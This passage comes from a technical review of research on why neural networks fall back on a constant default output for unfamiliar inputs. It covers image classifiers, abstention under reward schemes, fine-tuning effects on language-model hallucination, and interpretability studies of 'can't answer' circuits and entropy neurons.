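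This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that the signal weakens more in deeper layers, but the two studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues used new classes, and they measured activations at every position in the image before the network averaged them into a feature vector. Filters with the same norm over these positions can have different averages. For example, a filter with an activation of 4 at one of 16 positions and zero elsewhere has a norm of 4 and an average of 0.25, while a filter with an activation of 1 at all 16 positions has the same norm but an average of 1. Unfamiliar images with a few strong local responses could therefore have a large norm in the last block and still produce a short feature vector.

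Low-level texture seems to matter here too. Even in the second-to-last block, the norm separated CIFAR-10 from street-view house numbers with an AUROC of 98.7, but from Places365 scenes with only 84.6, while softmax confidence reached 88.4 on the scenes. Yu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the scenes being about as visually complex as CIFAR-10 photographs. They add that very complex images can activate the early layers strongly.

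A more dramatic case comes from *TAPIOCA* (Sharma, Naim and colleagues, 2026), which investigated why removing certain layers from a specialized language model can improve its accuracy on other tasks. One analysis approximated the model's third layer with a matrix $W$ fitted to the layer's inputs and outputs on two sets of exam questions, one on mathematics, close to the model's specialization, and one on religion, far from it. The median gain $\lVert Wx\rVert/\lVert x\rVert$ was 1.22 for mathematics and 8.49 for religion, with some tokens above 100. For religion, nearly all of the layer's effect was along a single direction.

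These gains are those of the fitted matrices, and the layer's own gains can differ. Least squares weights large outputs heavily, so a few extreme tokens can dominate the fit. Suppose 100 tokens have the same input of length 1, and the layer returns an output of length 1 for 99 of them and of length 600 for the last, all in the same direction. The best-fitting matrix multiplies every input by 6.99, so its median gain is 6.99, even though the layer's gain was 1 for 99 of the tokens. Real tokens differ in direction, which gives the fit more freedom, but such outliers would produce a long tail of large gains and a single dominant direction. Reporting the median of the layer's actual output-to-input ratios would show whether its typical gain is as large as the fitted matrices suggest.

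The third layer was also not among the layers whose removal improved accuracy. Layer 25 was, but its median gain on the religion questions was only 1.09. Religion is also unfamiliar only relative to the model's later training, since a general language model's original training text almost certainly covers it.

Sharma and colleagues also found evidence that shifted inputs can enlarge internal representations. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and compared competition problems with questions from a general knowledge test. From the middle layers onward, the vectors for different tokens were farther apart on the general questions. Setting one selected layer's contribution to zero raised accuracy on those questions from 36.7 to 38.9 percent. None of these experiments measured the distance between the model's predictions and the OCS. Llama models also normalize the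 final vector before the output layer, so a larger internal vector need not produce larger logits.

### Failing to excite the learned directions

The exceptions suggest that unfamiliarity alone is not enough for reversion. The input must produce little signal along the directions the network learned to amplify, and the constants that remain without that signal must be close to the OCS. Adversarial changes target those directions, impulse noise may imitate a feature that lies along them, and scaling an input increases whatever signal it already had.

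An unfamiliar feature that overlaps less with the strong directions can still produce a larger signal than a familiar one if it is long enough. In the earlier example with two strong directions, a familiar feature produced a squared signal of 8.6, and an unfamiliar one of the same length produced 2.7. Doubling the unfamiliar feature's length would raise its squared signal to 10.8, even though only 30 percent of its energy lies in the strong directions.

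Stated this way, the condition risks being circular, because an input that excites none of the amplified directions produces a small signal by definition. It becomes a prediction only if one can say beforehand which inputs will excite those directions. To try this with the portraits, one could train a second network on the same faces to estimate something unrelated to skin texture, such as the width of the face, then add the same impulse noise to its inputs. If the wrinkle explanation is right, the noise should enlarge the features much less in this network than in the one that estimates age.

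## How the loss and the training examples set the default

Reversion to a constant is useful only if the constant corresponds to a sensible decision. A classifier that reverts to the label marginal still names a class, however unfamiliar the image. Kang and colleagues showed that with a different loss, the same reversion can lead a network to abstain. In fine-tuned language models, the default output seems to depend more on the examples the model could not fit well than on the training set as a whole.

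### Making abstention the default

In selective classification, a system may decline to answer. Kang and colleagues' reward networks perform this task, with 1 point for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4,$$

so answering pays only when $p$ is above 0.8. A blind guess among ten equally common classes has $p = 0.1$, which gives the OCS of −3.5 per class. A system that picks the action with the highest predicted reward will therefore abstain when its predictions reach the OCS.

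As Kang and colleagues added more noise to CIFAR-10 photographs of automobiles, the predicted rewards approached the OCS and the system abstained more often.

Predictions don't have to revert far for the system to abstain. If the network starts by predicting a reward of 1 for its chosen class and then moves a fraction $s$ of the distance to the OCS, the predicted reward is $1 - 4.5s$, which drops below zero once $s$ passes 2/9, or 22 percent. If the penalty for a mistake were only 1 point, the OCS would be −0.8 per class and the prediction would have to move 56 percent of the distance, so a harsher penalty makes the system abstain after less reversion.

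The default also depends on the label shares. In the earlier example where 99 percent of transactions are legitimate, always answering "legitimate" earns an average of 0.95 points under the same rewards, so the default is to approve the transaction. Abstention is the default only if no class has more than 80 percent of the labels.

### Reward prediction against ordinary classification

Kang and colleagues compared reward prediction with two alternatives on CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets. One was an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy to predict the best action. The best action for a training image is always to name its true class, so the training data contained no examples of abstaining. The other was an oracle classifier, meant as an upper bound, whose confidence the researchers had recalibrated on the unfamiliar test data. It abstained whenever its largest probability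 fell below the threshold implied by the rewards.

The reward predictor, the oracle and the ordinary classifier earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the shift grew, the reward predictor and the oracle abstained more often, while the classifier almost never did. The reward predictor's lead over the classifier widened, and was large compared with the gap between the reward predictor and the oracle. The classifier lost points because it almost always answered, even when it was less likely to be right. A system that always answers earns 0.75 points per image when it is right 95 percent of the time, but loses 1.5 points per image when it is right half the time.

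The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to use the same classifier and abstain when its confidence is below 80 percent. This rule needs no retraining and, unlike the oracle, no data from the unfamiliar distribution. For an ideal predictor, it would make the same decisions as reward prediction, because the predicted reward is $5p - 4$. It would also benefit from reversion, since the largest probability falls as predictions approach a balanced label marginal. The experiments therefore show that the default matters, but not that using it requires changing the loss. Kang and colleagues say that their method is probably no better than the best existing ones. Inputs that push predictions away from the OCS, such as adversarial images, would also undermine their method.

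### Right-or-wrong grading

The same arithmetic applies to language model benchmarks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that if a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess always scores at least as well as "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined used this scoring.

The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. At a threshold of 0.8 the penalty is 4, which gives Kang and colleagues' scheme. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) These rules determine which answers are worth giving, but they don't by themselves make a model's confidence fall on unfamiliar questions.

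### Language models and their unfamiliar examples

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text supplies most of its knowledge, and fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples teaches it how to respond. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studied how a model answers when a question resembles the fine-tuning data in style but requires knowledge that the pretrained model lacks. The paper used Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that is now far behind the best systems.

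Their hypothesis is that the model falls back on

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for fine-tuning example $i$. This is the formula for the OCS, except that the sum covers only the unfamiliar examples. For a familiar question, fine-tuning can build on associations the model already has. For an unfamiliar one, it can still lower the loss by teaching the model what sort of answer such questions usually get.

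One test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. A question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70 percent, and half of the fine-tuning examples were unfamiliar. In one version of the data, the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters. In the other, the familiar examples kept that even spread, but the correct answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C.

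Both models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on evenly distributed answers approached an even spread across the letters. The other model's predictions approached 50 percent B and 50 percent C, including on questions whose correct answer was A or D.

This result helps to distinguish the new hypothesis from ordinary reversion. Across the whole uneven dataset, the shares are 12.5 percent for A, 37.5 for B, 37.5 for C and 12.5 for D. Reversion to the OCS of all the fine-tuning data would therefore put a combined 25 percent of the probability on A and D, whereas the new hypothesis predicts none. The gap is not large, though, and the paper shows the predictions only as plots.

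A test on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, shows the distinction more clearly. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each question from the pretrained model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then fine-tuned three models.

| Answers in the fine-tuning data | Behavior as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More wrong answers |
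| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | More "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for a random selection of questions, the correct answer for the rest | No change in how often the model abstained |

The random version is the control, with the same share of "I don't know" labels as the version that reserved them for unfamiliar questions. Only the model trained on the latter abstained more as familiarity fell. If the overall share of these labels set the default, both models should have drifted toward the same rate of abstention.

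*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) builds on a similar idea. It estimates how well a model knows each fact and uses that estimate in fine-tuning. The resulting models were about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuned models on the tasks they were trained for, and better at indicating when they didn't know an answer.

### Rewards that favor guessing or abstaining

Kang, Wallace and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries responses and receives a reward for each. The reward was +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining earned −3 in one scheme and 0 in the other.

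A blind guess among four options earns

$$\tfrac14 \times 2 - \tfrac34 \times 3 = -1.75$$

on average. That is better than −3 but worse than 0, so the best response to a completely unfamiliar question is to guess under one scheme and to abstain under the other. The models did just that as the questions became less familiar.

The scheme that penalizes abstention is equivalent to right-or-wrong grading, because adding 3 to every reward and dividing by 5 gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under the other scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 60 percent confident in its answer.

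### Conservative reward models

Checking every long response during reinforcement learning is slow and expensive, so researchers often train a reward model, a network that predicts how good a response is. Reward models also have defaults. Kang, Wallace and colleagues trained some to judge whether answers were correct. Half of the answers in the familiar training examples were correct, while those in the unfamiliar examples were all correct in one version and all wrong in another. As test examples became less familiar, the predictions moved toward "correct" in the first version and "wrong" in the second.

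A reward model with an optimistic default can teach a language model to make things up. In experiments on biographies and plot summaries, the researchers gave 2 points for each true fact and subtracted 3 for each false one. If the reward model gives an invented detail a 70 percent chance of being true, including it earns an expected 0.5 points. At 20 percent, including it loses an expected 2 points, so leaving it out is better.

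To give it a pessimistic default, the conservative reward model was trained from Llama 2 7B on responses that Llama 2 7B had written. Topics unfamiliar to the reward model were therefore also unfamiliar to the model that wrote the responses, so the responses about them were mostly false and received low scores. For comparison, a standard reward model was trained on GPT-3.5's responses to the same prompts. Those responses could include true facts unfamiliar to Llama 2 7B, which would train the reward model to score unfamiliar claims highly.

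FActScore, an automated tool that splits a text into separate facts and checks each one, provided the labels for both reward models. It also measured the share of true facts in the final texts.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Book and film plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

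The two reinforcement-learning models produced about the same number of true facts, but the conservative one produced fewer false ones, which raised its share of true facts. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the model with ordinary fine-tuning invented a small yellow dog and his owner, while the conservatively trained model gave one short sentence about puppets.

The pessimistic default may not explain all of the conservative reward model's advantage. That model trained on Llama's own writing, which it also scored during reinforcement learning, while the standard one trained on another model's writing. Some of the advantage could come from this closer match. A cleaner comparison would use Llama's responses for both reward models and change only the labels on unfamiliar facts. Evaluating the final texts with something other than FActScore would also help, since any systematic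 errors in FActScore would affect both the training labels and the results.

### A learned default without biases

Kang, Wallace and colleagues present this default as related to reversion to the OCS, but they measured the models' outputs and not their feature norms. In their explanation, a model learns its default from fine-tuning examples that it fits poorly, rather than falling back on a constant that remains in the biases once the input signal has faded.

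Llama 2 has no bias terms to supply a constant output, and its final normalization step would restore a weak signal to roughly normal strength. A constant output would have to come from something that all the prompts share, such as their wording or format, much as the average image can act as a bias in a network trained on digits.

A model could learn a default answer to unfamiliar questions in at least two ways. It might contain a signal that a question is unfamiliar and learn to attach a particular answer to that signal. Or the evidence for any specific answer might get weaker on unfamiliar questions, leaving the shared part of the prompt to determine the output. Fine-tuning would then fit the effect of that shared part mostly to the unfamiliar examples, because the familiar ones already have strong evidence of their own. The outputs in these experiments are compatible with both explanations.

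Separately, unfamiliar fine-tuning examples can make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a mixture of known and unknown facts. As the models learned the unknown facts, their accuracy on other facts they already knew fell by about 15 percentage points. That accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

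Kaplan and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the models had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge, by teaching a model the countries of up to a million invented places. Accuracy on real places fell by as much as 39 points when the invented places had names like "Bergadena", built from pieces of real names, but by at most 4 points when they had random identifiers instead. A general habit should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so interference between similar names is the more likely cause. The experiment doesn't contradict the learned default, however, because it tested questions that the model had originally answered correctly, not unfamiliar ones.

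### The "can't answer" default in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a default inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They approximated parts of the model with a network of 30 million units that are easier to interpret, worked out which units led to a given response, and then tested their conclusions by changing activations in the original model. (They call these units "features", a different meaning from the feature vectors discussed so far.)

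When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it can't find a record of him. The researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" units, which units that respond to the chat format switch on by default for any request. If the question is about Michael Jordan, units for familiar people and known answers suppress the group, and Haiku answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer units for the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport.

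The same circuit may explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer units, even though the model lacked the answer. Suppressing those units strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

Fine-tuning seems to have created this default. Outside the chat format, Haiku completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball", a plausible guess for that kind of sentence.

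This resembles reversion because a default takes over when familiar evidence is missing. But here the constant input comes from the chat format, which acts as a bias, and other units that respond to unknown names reinforce it. Lindsey and colleagues did not test whether the internal vectors for unfamiliar names were shorter.

Their account of the circuit is also incomplete. Activating the unknown-name units was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the units' normal activations. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

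### Do other models answer by default?

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe nearly the opposite pattern in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the largest logit among words that begin an admission of ignorance with the largest among all other words, then calculated how much each part of the network contributed to the difference. Contributions in favor of answering built up over roughly the first 80 percent of the layers, even when the model eventually abstained. Contributions in favor of abstaining mostly came later and were often too weak to change the outcome.

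The build-up need not mean that these models answer by default. By this measure, they wrongly favored answering on 27 percent of unanswerable questions, but they also wrongly favored abstaining on 32 percent of answerable ones. The comparison may also exaggerate the early contributions, because it is between the highest logit from a huge vocabulary and the highest from a short list, and the highest of many numbers tends to be larger than the highest of a few. If the logits were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 100,000 would be about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 20 about 1.9.

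When the researchers removed the components they had classified as promoting answers, 32 percent of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and only 3 percent flipped the other way. These components seem to help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, as well as pushing it toward an answer.

The two studies also used different questions. Lindsey and colleagues asked about unknown people, while many of the questions in the larger study lacked a definitive answer or came with a passage that didn't contain the answer. A model could decline by default on one kind of question and answer by default on another.

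### Word frequencies as a default

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that a bias vector stores some of the word frequencies that make up a language model's OCS before fine-tuning. They studied BERT and GPT-2, two older model families that add this vector in a normalization step just before the output layer. Removing the vector made rare words more probable and common words less so, which moved the average prediction toward a uniform distribution.

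In the smallest GPT-2, the divergence between the average prediction and the word frequencies rose from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest, it rose only to 0.17, so larger models must encode the frequencies mostly elsewhere. Fine-tuning the small GPT-2 on abstracts of machine-learning papers raised the correlation between its bias and the word frequencies in those abstracts from 0.38 to 0.62.

This is the closest parallel in language models to biases that store the label marginal. The evidence is clearer than on balanced image benchmarks because word frequencies are far from uniform. But Kobayashi and colleagues averaged predictions over ordinary text and did not test whether unfamiliar text moves predictions toward the output the bias alone would produce.

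Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that directly shift predictions toward or away from the word frequencies. One of them, in Pythia 410M, brings predictions closer to the frequencies by unexpectedly making common words less likely, apparently because the model overpredicts these words relative to how often they occur. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) extended this work to neurons that mainly affect the prediction of rare tokens.

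The same researchers also studied "entropy neurons", which lower confidence by making the final vector longer. These neurons add length in directions that the output weights map to nearly zero. The normalization step then divides the whole vector by its increased length, which shrinks the part that affects the logits. Suppose that part has length 10 and an entropy neuron adds 17.3 at right angles to it. The vector's total length doubles to about 20, so after normalization the part that affects the logits is half as large as it would be without the neuron.

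GPT-2 adds the bias after this division, so the bias keeps its full size. A strong enough entropy neuron would therefore move predictions toward the output of the bias alone, which Kobayashi and colleagues' results suggest gives common words higher probability. Llama 2 also has entropy neurons but no such bias, so its predictions would move toward a uniform distribution.

When a passage repeats, GPT-2 becomes very confident about what comes next. Suppressing a single entropy neuron during the repetition reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to a further 70 percent, so the neuron normally limits that confidence.

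So in these models, a longer vector before normalization can come with a less confident prediction, the opposite of the pattern in image classifiers. Testing whether language models revert for the reason Kang and colleagues proposed would require measuring the signal after normalization and after multiplication by the output weights, and comparing it between familiar and unfamiliar questions.
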